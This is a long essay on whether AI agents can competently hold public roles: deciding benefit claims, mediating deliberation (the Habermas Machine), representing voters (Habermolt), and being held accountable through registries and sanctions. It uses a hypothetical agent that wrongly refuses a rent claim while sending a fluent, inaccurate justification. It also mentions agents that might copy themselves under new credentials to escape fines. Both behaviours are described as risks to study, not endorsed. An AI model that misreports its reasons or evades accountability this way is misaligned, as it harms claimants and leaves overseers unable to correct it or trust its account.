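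A more relevant experiment would keep the order the same and change who gives it. The instruction to delete a comment from the public record could come from the mayor, from the resident who wrote the comment, or from a judge who has ruled it defamatory. Researchers could then compare the model's internal activity with what it does. If the internal activity clearly differed between the three cases but the model deleted the comment every time, working on its behaviour would probably be better than teaching it more about mayors and judges.

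## Can a system that cannot answer for itself be competent?

If a city clerk wrongly deletes a comment from the public record, her manager can ask her why, reprimand her, and tell her to apologise to the person who wrote it. The manager can switch off or retrain an AI agent that makes the same error, but some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that the agent could ever answer for the mistake. They argue that a system can perform well and still lack something that public life requires of its participants.

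Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent decide claims for help with rent, and nobody with savings above 10,000 qualifies. Ruth has 4,000 in the bank and 9,000 in compensation for an injury at work. By law, the agency must ignore injury compensation, but the agent counts it and refuses her claim. In a clear, polite letter, it explains that her savings exceed the limit and that the limit keeps scarce money for people with nothing to fall back on. It adds that it considered her circumstances carefully and is sorry to disappoint her.

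### What a speaker commits to

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people who speak to reach an understanding claim at once that what they say is true, that it is right by the norms they share with their listeners, and that they mean it. They also expect that listeners may challenge any of these claims and ask for reasons. Even a liar relies on the claim to sincerity, because a lie works only on someone who assumes the speaker is sincere.

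The philosopher Paolo Monti applies this theory to language models in *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) and *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A competent speaker claims truth, rightness and sincerity, and can defend these claims if someone challenges them.
2. The defence draws on the speaker's own relations to the facts, to other people, and to an inner life.
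3. A language model has no such relations. It produces its sentences from the writing of people who had them.
4. A language model's communicative competence is therefore at most derivative.

The agent's letter to Ruth makes a claim of each kind: that her savings exceed the limit, that refusing her is fair, and that the agent is sorry. Premise 3 is most convincing about the apology, since there is no good evidence that the agent is sorry about anything. It is less convincing about truth, because Monti was writing about chatbots, whereas this agent can open Ruth's file and look up her balance, as a clerk who had never met her would. Monti wrote in 2024 that models might soon interact more directly with the real world, but he doubted that this would give them the kind of relation people have with the world they live in.

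Monti thinks that a claim to rightness depends on a relationship between equals, who must be able to exchange roles. A clerk who refuses Ruth this year might need help with her own rent next year, but the agent never will. That difference is real, but it is unclear why it should prevent the agent from working out what the rule requires.

Monti also argues that a model can't question the guidelines its developer sets. If the developer bans a word, he writes, the model can't use the word or contest the ban. That claim is too strong, because current models can criticise a rule at length, as many did in the experiment on evading bad rules. But their criticism doesn't change the rule. An agent might agree with Ruth that the savings limit is too low and still apply it to the next claimant.

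Both papers are by the same philosopher and are best read as a single argument that he revised. In 2024, he described language models as authors who join public discussion without being equals in it, and he thought they could help people who struggle to express themselves. By 2026, he was calling them "linguistic machines". He borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is knowing the rules of a language, and performance, which is using it. He now says a model gives a communicative performance without full communicative competence. He still grants it a derivative competence, so his view of what models lack has changed less than his view of why it matters. His question has shifted from who should answer for what a model writes to what models do to the people who talk to them.

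Suppose the agent's letters always describe help with rent as "support for people unable to provide for themselves", although the legislature created it as a right. Ruth might start to think of her claim as begging and decide not to appeal. Monti calls this *value capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for an institution's ready-made version of a value taking over a person's own thinking. He considers it a possible form of domination, because Ruth has no say in the wording. Official forms have always used loaded language, but the agent can also adapt its wording to each reader. Monti presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

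### Judgement as the work of a community

Another objection is that the agent may be able to explain itself but is still not entitled to judge. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this case in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. For Arendt, a political judgement cannot be proved true, but it is more than a preference, because the person making it claims that other people, who are also judging, ought to agree. People can make such a claim only if they share enough common sense with the others to see the matter from their positions.

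Abiri takes a further premise from the legal scholar Robert Post, who thinks a community trusts judges partly because they commit to living in the community their judgements help shape. Post writes that AI "cannot be a member of any human community". If Post is right, an AI system's rulings lack the authority of law. Abiri argues that this would be true even if everyone could see exactly how the system reached them.

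Ruth's claim needs little of this kind of judgement because the law already settles it. But suppose the 9,000 had come from neighbours who raised it online after a fire in her flat, and no law or ruling covered such gifts. Whoever decides whether to count the money also decides what later claimants and their neighbours can expect. An AI system might accurately predict what most residents would say. Post compares this to a jury taking an opinion poll when it should decide for itself whether somebody acted reasonably. The people polled haven't heard from Ruth or argued with one another, and doing either might have changed their minds. Habermas similarly held that justifying a norm requires a real discussion, not one that a single mind imagines.

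Abiri also gives evidence that AI systems judge badly. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, answered "It's wrong" to the question "Can I kill a tyrant?" but "It's okay" when "Tyrant" was capitalised. This evidence comes from a 2021 system and supports a different conclusion, because Delphi would still not be a member of any community if a developer made its judgements more consistent.

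It is also doubtful that a judge has to be a member. Several small Pacific states appoint judges from Australia and New Zealand, who may go home when their term ends. Their rulings bind people because the state gave the judges authority and the parties can argue before them. An elected legislature could give an AI agent authority too, and Ruth could send it her arguments. The most obvious remaining objection to letting the agent decide her claim is that nobody can hold it to account.

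### What a penalty means to an AI agent

The argument from accountability has these premises:

1. Anyone who takes part in public life must be open to blame, able to bear a penalty, and able to make amends.
2. Penalties and amends cost the wrongdoer something, so they require a wrongdoer with something to lose.
3. An AI agent has no property, reputation or stake of its own.

An AI agent therefore cannot be an accountable participant. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists three ways to enforce the duties of human agents (ending the relationship, legal penalties and informal sanctions) and concludes that all three are very difficult to apply to AI. *Superintelligence and Law* considers measures designed for AI agents, such as disabling, modifying or destroying them, or confiscating their assets. Disabling the agent that refused Ruth would protect other claimants, but it is hard to say what the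 agent would lose.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses the objection that penalties work on people by frustrating desires and causing fear or pain, none of which an AI agent has. It gives the behaviourist reply that we can predict whether a penalty will change what an agent does without knowing whether the agent feels anything. NormGym gives this some support, because its models learned most from their own punishments, and we can observe this without assuming that they minded being punished.

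A penalty can therefore teach an agent without being a loss to it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats sanctions partly as corrective feedback. But if only correction matters, "penalty" is misleading, because the agency could get the same result by retraining the agent before it did anything wrong.

Correction also leaves out what the victim may want. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) argues that the public will probably want to punish AI systems, and cites a warning that the usual tools, "from apology to jail time", may be unavailable or unsatisfying. Ruth's agent could apologise, but its apology would be worth little because it could send 10,000 claimants a moving apology in an afternoon. When a clerk apologises, she admits a fault she might have preferred to hide, and Ruth can expect her to remember it and be more careful.

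One response is to give AI agents something to lose. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* reports an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that agents that own property could be deterred as people and companies are. It suggests requiring agents to hold registered capital or insurance, a modern version of the *peculium*, the fund that Roman law let a slave manage. But it warns that an agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as dishonest owners close an indebted company and open another. For example, an agent that could move its money to a copy and register the copy for 100 could escape a fine of 50,000.

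Informal sanctions have the same weakness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Cephu, an accomplished hunter whose band punished him. Even its lowest-status members could take part, and the punishment ended when he rejoined the band. This worked on someone who had to go on living among the people he had offended. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether disapproval from other AI agents changes how an agent behaves later. It cannot do so if the agent is created for a single task and then deleted.

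Premise 1, however, is too demanding even for people. If a clerk misread the law on compensation, the agency, not the clerk, would normally repay Ruth, though the clerk might get a reprimand from her manager. Much of the accountability in public administration therefore already belongs to the office rather than to the individual who made the mistake.

### Judging the agent by what it does

One reply to all three arguments is that competence depends on what a system does. A diplomat may know the local parking rules perfectly even though no local court can fine him. Philosophers who make normative competence a condition of responsibility can accept this reply, because something may meet one condition without meeting the rest.

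In Ruth's case, this reply doesn't help the agent, which applied the wrong rule and defended the result. But it does show that a fluent justification is poor evidence of competence. Monti warns that a chatbot's explanation may be just text that resembles the explanations people usually give. He would like models to show which training sources influenced their statements. That would do little for Ruth, who needs to know which fact and which rule led to the refusal.

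The agent wrote that it refused Ruth because of her savings. Testers could check this by changing her file. If they remove the 9,000 and the agent still refuses her, the explanation was false. This test matters because, as Abiri warns, machine learning in public offices may base decisions on statistical patterns and not on the facts of the individual case. If 90% of applicants with a large recent deposit turned out to have too much money, refusing Ruth because of her deposit would be a reasonable guess about people like her, but the law entitles her to a decision about her own savings.

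They could also test how the agent responds to a challenge. Suppose 100 claimants whom it wrongly refused point out that the law exempts injury compensation, and 100 whom it rightly refused cite an exemption that doesn't exist. An agent that reverses 95 refusals in the first group and 5 in the second is responding to reasons. One that reverses 95 in the first and 80 in the second is mostly giving in to anyone who complains. Claimants like Ruth would usually win their appeals under either agent. The second agent would look open to criticism while paying people who didn't qualify and refusing anyone too discouraged to write.

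Habermas's requirement that speakers be ready to justify their claims has two parts. One is the ability to find reasons, state them accurately and revise a decision when somebody offers better ones. This ability is part of competence, and testers can measure it. The other part, which testing cannot establish, is *standing*, a position in which others can rightly demand an answer from the speaker and the speaker's decisions can bind them.

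Suppose the agent improved until it wrongly refused only one claimant in 10,000. It would probably be more competent than most clerks. But if Ruth were that one claimant, somebody would still have to hear her complaint, overturn the refusal and pay her.

### Who answers to Ruth?

That somebody could be a person or an organisation. Monti himself suggested in 2024 that people act as "moral proxies" for language models. They would disclose that a model wrote a text and who brought it into the discussion, and be ready to defend the text's claims. He finds a precedent in Habermas's remarks on animals, which take part in human interactions while the humans keep all the responsibility.

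Monti thinks responsibility should be spread among owners, developers, users and those who share the text, and that people should judge each case by who played the decisive part. This is sensible for a misleading post on social media, but it could do Ruth serious harm. The developer might say that the agency wrote the instructions, the agency might say that a contractor installed the system, and the contractor might say that the model misread the law. She needs the agency to name one responsible official before the agent decides its first claim. That official must be able to read her file and reverse the decision, because forwarding a second letter from the agent would not answer her.

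The organisation also needs a reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose each wrongful refusal saves an agency 3,000, and one in ten of the people it wrongly refuses appeals and wins. If the agency only has to pay the successful appellants what it owed them, it still saves an average of 2,700 per wrongful refusal. Penalties alone would remove the gain only if each successful appeal cost the agency 30,000.

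A better remedy would be to make the agency reopen every case with the same mistake. If the agent had counted injury compensation against 200 claimants, Ruth's appeal would lead to payments totalling 600,000, mostly to people who would never have appealed. The agent may have an advantage over human staff in this respect. Fifty clerks might each misread the law in a different way and leave few notes, whereas one agent would probably have repeated the same error, and a search of its records could find the victims. The agency could then make amends more fully than it usually can now, although the agent would not have made amends itself.

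### Companies and non-citizens

Companies are a precedent for participants in public life that are neither people nor citizens. They can't vote or feel remorse, yet they sign contracts, speak in public debates and pay damages, so they are a good counterexample to the view that only a being with feelings can bear a penalty. *Positive Alignment* (2026), citing Hadfield and Koh, describes two ways of extending accountability to AI agents. One makes developers or owners strictly liable for what their agents do. The other makes agents legal persons, which may own resources to meet their obligations.

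The comparison with companies supports the second model less than it seems to, because an AI agent that owns itself has nobody behind it comparable to a company's owners and managers. A fine hurts a company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs, and a court can question those managers under oath. If a private contractor ran the rent scheme, the agency could cancel the contract, and the contractor's directors would care.

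An account in the agent's name could still work as insurance for victims who can't trace an owner. But Ruth knows which agency refused her, and it has money. In her case, making the agent a legal person would mainly let the agency blame the agent.

Hadfield and her co-authors avoid part of the dispute by writing that they are "not imagining that AI agents are themselves citizens" with political views to express. Their theory also doesn't require agents to share Arendt's common world or mean what they say. That seems a sufficient answer to Arendt and Habermas if an AI agent only buys stock for a retailer.

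It is not enough for Ruth. Hadfield and her co-authors expect agents to decide claims for public benefits before long, and an agent that decides Ruth's claim exercises public power over her whether or not anyone calls it a citizen. They also suggest that reputation can help control how agents behave, since businesses may avoid an agent known for taking bribes or ignoring court orders. But Ruth and other claimants have nowhere else to apply, so the agent would not lose them because of a bad reputation.

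A human clerk might have made the same mistake as the agent, and nobody would have questioned her standing to decide. An agent might also have caught her mistake, and she could have used its advice without settling whether it understood anything or belonged to the community. The case is harder when the agent drafts the decision and the clerk signs it. She has the standing to decide, but she also needs enough competence to notice when a well-written letter applies the wrong rule, and enough time to check.

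## How much competence different public roles require

No single level of competence can qualify an AI system for every public role. An AI agent that misreads one file in fifty can be useful to a clerk who has time to check its drafts. If the same agent decided 50,000 claims a year by itself, it would get 1,000 of them wrong. If agents voted on people's behalf and miscast one vote in fifty, always for the same side, they would shift the margin by four percentage points, enough to reverse many elections.

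The tolerable error rate also depends on whether anyone can notice and reverse a mistake. In some roles, even a system that never made a mistake would be objectionable.

| Role | What the system must understand | What an error costs | Who can correct it | Objection to a perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing and advising citizens | The facts, and where advice turns into steering | A missed deadline, or a vote based on false information | The citizen, if she checks elsewhere | Weak |
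| Mediating a deliberation | What each participant thinks, and which disagreements are real | A group statement that leaves some members out | The participants, if they can see one another's opinions | Moderate |
| Applying rules to individuals | The law, the facts of the case, and what any discretion is for | Somebody's income, home or liberty | An appeal body, if it gets the real reasons | Strong |
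| Representing or voting for people | What a person thinks now, and might think after hearing others | A public decision that most people oppose | Almost nobody, once the agents have voted | Very strong |

### Formal decisions and the informal public sphere

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, draw one main line across these roles. The journal *Minds and Machines* accepted the paper in January 2026. They reviewed projects mostly from the year or so after the release of GPT-4, and found four uses for language models:

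- *Summarising* what people have said, as when a government receives thousands of comments on a proposal.
- *Aggregating* opinions into a few statements that many people can support. In one project, GPT-4 wrote new statements on abortion policy, and 84% of participants said the one assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".
- *Representing* people by predicting what they would think about questions they have not answered. One team tried this with survey data from Brazil's 2022 election.
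- *Facilitating* a discussion, for example by asking follow-up questions or keeping a chat on topic.

Lazar and Manuali assess these uses against six democratic values. Some of the values concern the results of democracy, and others concern the process itself. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result is the same.
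2. Where people have unequal power and disagree deeply, they need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disputes.
3. Governments should therefore keep language models well clear of formal decision-making.
4. In the *informal public sphere*, people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account. Language models can strengthen it.

Premise 2 is easiest to see in a close vote. If a town approves a homeless shelter by 5,100 votes to 4,900, the losers can demand a recount. If a model instead infers from residents' writing that 51% would approve, the losers have no ballots to recount, and a different model might have estimated 49%.

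The distinction between formal and informal roles is hard to maintain, though. Suppose the councillors vote themselves but have read only a model's summary of 3,000 public comments. Lazar and Manuali recognise that summarising can, in extreme cases, become a way of deciding, because it turns many views into one output. They also note that civil servants' summaries probably lose information and contain bias, so a model could be an improvement without being perfect. Linking each point in the summary to the comments behind it would help.

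The line also depends on a role's formal authority rather than its influence. A chatbot that advises half the voters in a country has no formal power, yet it could affect an election more than any official does.

### Informing and advising citizens

A resident might ask a chatbot when voter registration closes, what the council can legally do about a disputed shelter, and which candidate is closest to her views. The first question only requires the chatbot to state a fact. The second requires it to treat both sides of the dispute even-handedly. The third requires it to find out which issues she cares about without suggesting which ones she ought to care about.

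A voter can correct a wrong deadline by checking the election office's website, but the public has a harder time correcting one. If a newspaper prints the wrong deadline, the office will probably notice, and the paper can tell the same readers. If a chatbot gives the wrong deadline in 2,000 private conversations, perhaps nobody who knows better will ever see it. The developer can easily reduce this risk by having the chatbot refer all such questions to the official page, which takes much less competence than answering them.

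An AI system can also help citizens talk to one another. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations online. Users could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. When one person had the assistant, the other reported a better conversation. Both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, but their positions on policy did not change.

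That is about as good a result as one could hope for in this role, since the assistant improved the discussion without moving anyone towards a conclusion. However, it only shows what people reported, not how they later treated their opponents.

A perfectly competent adviser that people are free to ignore raises few objections. Librarians and citizens' advice offices do similar work. The main remaining worry is that if most residents of a town consult the same system, they may all come to see the shelter as, say, a question of cost, even if every answer was accurate.

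### The Habermas Machine

A mediator has more influence than an adviser because it puts a group's views into words. The best-known experiment with an AI mediator comes from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher, and tested with 5,734 people in the UK.

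People usually took part in groups of five. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election and kept the best-ranked drafts. The participants ranked these themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and ranked a revised set.

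To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

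The machine's lead over briefly trained volunteers is modest, and doesn't show that it would beat a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues also claim in their summary that outside judges rated its statements higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, the judges thought the machine's statements were less likely to be the writer's own opinion, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements fairly summarised the group's opinions or included the minority's view.

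The evidence that criticism helped is stronger. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour whatever they had worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that did not receive the criticisms. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that took the criticisms into account.

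Groups also agreed more after mediation, but agreement did not rise when people only read one another's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points and an evenly split group scored zero. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to match the UK population, gave similar results.

### What the machine counts as a good deliberation

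Agreement is not always an improvement. Everyone in the town might agree that the council should balance the needs of homeless people against those of the neighbours, but that would not help the council decide about the shelter.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design requires deliberation to produce agreement. In his reading, Habermas wanted people to enter a discussion open to agreement, but accepted that they might not reach it and thought any agreement should stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar objection from Volpe. The objection fairly describes what the developers trained the machine to do. But a group can still give the winning statement a low rating, and the procedure doesn't seem to prevent a statement from reporting that the group is divided.

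Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with one another. They write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone. At a public meeting, an opponent of the shelter might hear a nurse describe treating people for frostbite, and could question her. With the machine, he would learn of her experience only if the group statement included it.

This also makes some errors hard to detect. The opponent can tell when the statement omits his own view, but not when it distorts the nurse's. A mediator could publish the original opinions anonymously next to its statement, so that people could check how it represents other people's views as well as their own.

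Palomo Hernández criticises the Habermas Machine's definition of fairness as utilitarian because, he says, the machine picks whatever maximises the group's total satisfaction. The criticism is only partly right, since that description fits one version of a 2022 predecessor better than the Habermas Machine itself, which uses rankings.

The choice of method can change which option wins. Suppose the model predicts that four residents would rate "open the shelter now" at 8.5 out of 10 and a fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would give a one-year trial a 6. Opening now has the higher average, 7 against 6, and wins on rankings by four to one. The trial wins if the aim is to satisfy the unhappiest resident as far as possible. The mediator cannot work out which method to use just by predicting opinions well.

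In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) treat this flexibility as an advantage, because organisers can adjust the method to give minorities more weight. The original machine at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after processing the criticisms it gave minorities more than their share, without being instructed to. Only some groups would welcome this, so all of them should at least know about it beforehand.

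Palomo Hernández also notes that a language model generated the questions from the developers' examples, and the developers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. He concedes that a town could write its own questions for the machine. If it did, and used the statement to open a public meeting rather than close one, the remaining objections would be fairly mild.

### Applying rules to individuals

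Officials and judges decide what happens to a particular person, who usually can't opt out. Ruth's claim for help with her rent had a definite legal answer, which the agent got wrong. Many laws are less definite. For example, the legislature might let the agency waive its savings limit in cases of "exceptional hardship" and leave the official to judge whether a funeral or a broken boiler counts.

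Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit better with precedent. The judges had responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had, and the researchers could not make it act more like the judges by changing its instructions.

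On that evidence, the model was arguably the better judge, because a defendant's likeable character should not have affected the appeal. But a hardship rule exists so that officials will respond to a claimant's circumstances. An AI agent that closely followed past decisions might refuse a waiver for a kind of hardship the agency had never seen, even though the legislature meant the waiver to cover such cases. A single simulated appeal with a 2024 model can't show whether current models would make this mistake.

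The most instructive government deployment, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, used no language model. From 2015 to 2019, it looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. A student who earned 13,000 dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned 500 dollars every fortnight all year. The scheme would treat her as having hidden income while she was on benefits and require her to prove otherwise.

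A tribunal member ruled in 2017 that debts calculated this way had no legal basis, but the government continued the scheme for more than two years. In 2020, it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, worth 721 million Australian dollars. A royal commission later found that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

The software did its arithmetic correctly. A more capable system might have recognised that an average is poor evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and one that understood the law might have objected to the whole scheme. But officials had also received warnings, so a more capable system would have helped only if someone had been obliged to listen to it. Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either, because a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt without changing the method.

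### Why accurate outcomes are not enough

An agency can measure how often its agent is right about Ruth's savings, but not about the hardship waiver, because reasonable officials may disagree about whether a broken boiler is exceptional hardship. The quality of the waiver decision depends largely on the reasons for it.

An agency that gives reasons also commits itself to treating similar cases alike. If it says it granted one claimant a waiver because she spent her savings on a funeral, the next bereaved claimant can cite that reason, which he couldn't do if the agency had only said yes. The agency then has to grant him the same treatment or explain why his case is different.

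Courts have long judged official decisions partly by the reasons given for them. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, because the legal grounds the commission had given did not support it. The Court would not let the commission rely on a justification it had not used when it made the decision. The commission reconsidered, reached the same result on different grounds, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

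This standard is hard for a language model to meet, as the agent's letter to Ruth showed, so the agency would have to test whether the stated reasons produced the decisions.

Even if an agent always met this standard, it would still be unclear who answers for its decisions, so error rates are not the only reason to keep an official in charge. The agency could still, for example, let the agent approve clear claims by itself and pass every proposed refusal to an official. It is reasonable to demand less competence for approvals than for refusals, because a mistaken approval costs the agency some money, while a claimant who is mistakenly refused may lose her home.

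### Representing people and voting for them

A representative has to know what someone thinks about a question that person may never have considered. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents try to do this. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions without asking the user, write an opinion on their behalf, propose group statements, and rank the statements other agents propose. By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions.

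Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked alone than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without a topic interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who choose to give an interview may already hold more distinctive views.

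Shared errors of this kind are worse than random ones. Imagine that 5,200 of a town's 10,000 voters support the shelter and 4,800 oppose it, and that agents vote for all of them. If the agents misjudge one in ten people on each side, the shelter still wins with 5,160 votes. If they are right about every opponent but misjudge one in ten supporters, it loses with 4,680. The second set of agents gets the town's decision wrong even though it makes only 520 mistakes, compared with 1,000 for the first.

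Users could catch such mistakes, because the platform lets them edit everything and emails them each week about an action that may have misrepresented them. Of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had given an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Many of the other users probably never looked, since the platform is meant to spare people the effort, though it is possible that all 83 were satisfied. When someone did correct their agent's notes, the correction affected only its future opinions. When a new statement appeared, the platform placed it in the middle of each existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsidered, so someone who would have hated the statement was temporarily counted as lukewarm.

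Low and colleagues also found signs that statements which represent everybody tend to be vague. They compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions, using two language models as judges and not asking the users themselves. The platform's own method ranked first for representing the agents' users but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. But the judges disagreed sharply about how well its statements represented people. One preferred them to a standard summary 26% of the time and the other 87%, so the conflict between representing everybody and being specific may be smaller than it looks.

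Better models may fix many of these faults, but they would not resolve the deeper problem of whether an agent should vote according to a person's current view or the one she would hold after discussion. A resident might oppose the shelter today but change her mind if she heard the nurse speak. If her agent votes against the shelter, it ignores what discussion is supposed to achieve, but if it votes in favor, it casts her vote for something she does not believe, because of a speech she never heard. Even if the agent could predict both views perfectly, it might still have no right answer.

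Elected politicians sometimes vote for things their constituents oppose, but they do so openly, and their constituents can replace them. An agent that claims only to report its user's views cannot justify departing from them in the same way. A system that could predict everyone's vote would also show whoever runs it how everyone votes, which the secret ballot exists to prevent.

These objections are much weaker if the agent only drafts a comment for the council's consultation, and the resident has to read and approve it before it is submitted. But then she has to give the shelter some of the attention she hoped to save by using the agent.

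## Who would set the norms, and should AI agents enforce them?

A resident can read one comment before her agent submits it, but nobody can read everything a purchasing agent does in a day, so that agent needs another way to check its judgment. A human manager who gets a strange request from an official can ask a colleague, call a lawyer, or look up how people reacted to a similar case. In their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield and her co-authors propose digital institutions that would give AI agents similar help. They think even an agent that understood core democratic norms would struggle with the supplier cases without it.

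### Certificates, ratings and registries

Some of the proposals extend systems that websites already use. A *certificate authority* issues a certificate confirming that a bank's website really belongs to the bank, and can revoke it if the site falls below security standards. A similar body could certify that an agent respects legal requirements. But today's authorities have no way to check how an agent behaves. Agents would also need a standard procedure for inspecting each other's certificates, and some proof that the agent now running is the one that was certified.

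A *reputation network* would add a record of what the agent did after it was certified, like seller ratings on a shopping site. If the purchasing agent took a bribe in March, other agents could see this in April and refuse to deal with it, even if its certificate was still valid.

A *hash registry* lists digital fingerprints of known files. Organisations such as Thorn keep fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse so that platforms can find and block copies. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that parents and teachers could use a similar registry to control what an AI tutor shows to children. A registry works only for material that somebody has already classified, so it would not help with the official's email.

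### The official's message and the citizen panel

For new cases, Hadfield and her co-authors propose the *Model Specification Institution*. It would bring together members of the community, perhaps as a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury, to write down what they expect of AI agents. To help train agents, the institution would then produce examples of acceptable conduct and a *reward model*, a program that scores an agent's behaviour. It would also answer agents' questions while they are running.

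A retailers' trade association could set one up to deal with messages like the official's. It might work like this:

1. The institution's document commits members' agents to resisting political pressure when they choose suppliers.
2. A retailer decides whether to join. It may want the good name that comes with membership, or just want to spend less on supervising its agent.
3. The official asks the retailer to drop the supplier who opposed his re-election. The general rule is probably enough for the agent to see that it should keep buying.
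4. In another version of the message, the official accuses the supplier of unfair labour practices. The rule doesn't settle whether that is political pressure or a fair warning, so the agent asks the institution.
5. The institution puts the question to a human jury, or sends back a prediction of what a jury would decide. It regularly gives real cases to juries to keep the predictions accurate.

The NormGym results give this idea some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when the researchers told it the café's norm. But that norm was a single clear rule, and an agent with a general document still has to notice which emails the document applies to. Quick answers would help, because an agent that gets a reply in a second could ask about anything slightly odd. A human manager could not keep up with that many questions.

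Predicted juries are the weakest part of the design. Suppose the service answers 100,000 questions a day and real juries review 50 of those answers. If one answer in a thousand wrongly favoured officials, the juries would come across such an error only once every 20 days on average, and the service would make about 2,000 of these errors in that time.

Hadfield and her co-authors suggest that the state could provide an institution for matters that a community does not want to leave to individual retailers. Agents could ask it whether a court order is valid, and licensed lawyers could help it predict how the law would treat doubtful conduct, such as accepting a payment in cryptocurrency. The service for checking court orders seems the most useful and least controversial of all these proposals. Agents could use it to detect a forged order or confirm the small-claims judgment against the retailer,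 without anyone having to predict what the public thinks.

### Registering the agents

A bad rating has little effect if the agent can return the next day under another name. Hadfield argues in *PNAS* that highly autonomous agents will need a public, durable identity that others can trace. Companies already have such an identity. A customer can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders because the company has to register an address for legal papers.

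The contents of the register of agents should depend on who is liable for the agents' actions. If the law holds the user or developer responsible, the register has to link each agent to that person or business. If the law eventually lets agents own property and be sued in their own names, the register also has to record their assets.

Hadfield would have an AI agent's trading partners enforce the registration system. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new worker may legally work in the country, and banks have to check that a business is registered before they open an account for it. If everyone who dealt with an AI agent also had to check its registration, the state could stop a dangerous agent from trading by revoking its registration, which Hadfield calls a form of "off-switch".

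An official who controlled the register could abuse the same power to shut down a critic's business without passing a law or winning a court case, so the law would need to limit the grounds for revocation and allow a quick appeal. A private register would be harder for an official to control, but it could only be used to settle disputes among its members, so anyone else harmed by a registered agent would still need a public one.

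### Citizens or experts?

Hadfield and her co-authors insist that AI developers should not pick the members of a Model Specification Institution. Democratic procedures should determine how the members are chosen, as the law does for judges and juries.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine why the public should have a say when ethicists or other experts could write the norms. One answer is that people disagree about which norms are right, and nobody has a proof that would justify imposing a particular set. Letting everyone affected take part may provide a political justification instead.

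Steingrüber and Baum find this most promising as an argument about coercion. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If the user can easily go to a shop or switch to another assistant, the refusal coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. But if everyone has to shop through that assistant, whoever wrote its norms controls what she eats. The retailers' association could move from the first situation to the second. Membership is formally voluntary, but a retailer has little choice if insurers and online marketplaces will only work with members.

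They also raise two difficulties for public participation. First, any vote or discussion needs rules, and somebody has to justify those rules before the vote can justify anything else. Second, people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. A panel might easily decide that agents must not take bribes, but never settle what to do about a supplier whose salesperson makes racial remarks.

The difficulty about rules is manageable within a working democracy, where a legislature can set the procedure and voters can replace the legislature. It is more serious for an AI company with users in a hundred countries, because those users share no legislature. To address the lack of agreement, Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public input. In the salesperson's case, experts could explain discrimination law, and the panel could decide how much more the community expects.

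The size of a panel matters as well as who picks it. Suppose 55% of a community thinks that retailers should ignore the salesperson's remarks. A randomly chosen jury of 11 who voted their existing opinions would side with that majority only about 63% of the time. A random panel of 501 would do so about 99% of the time. A small jury can still be useful, because its members can hear evidence and argue, but its verdict is weak evidence of what the community thinks.

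### How much power public panels have had

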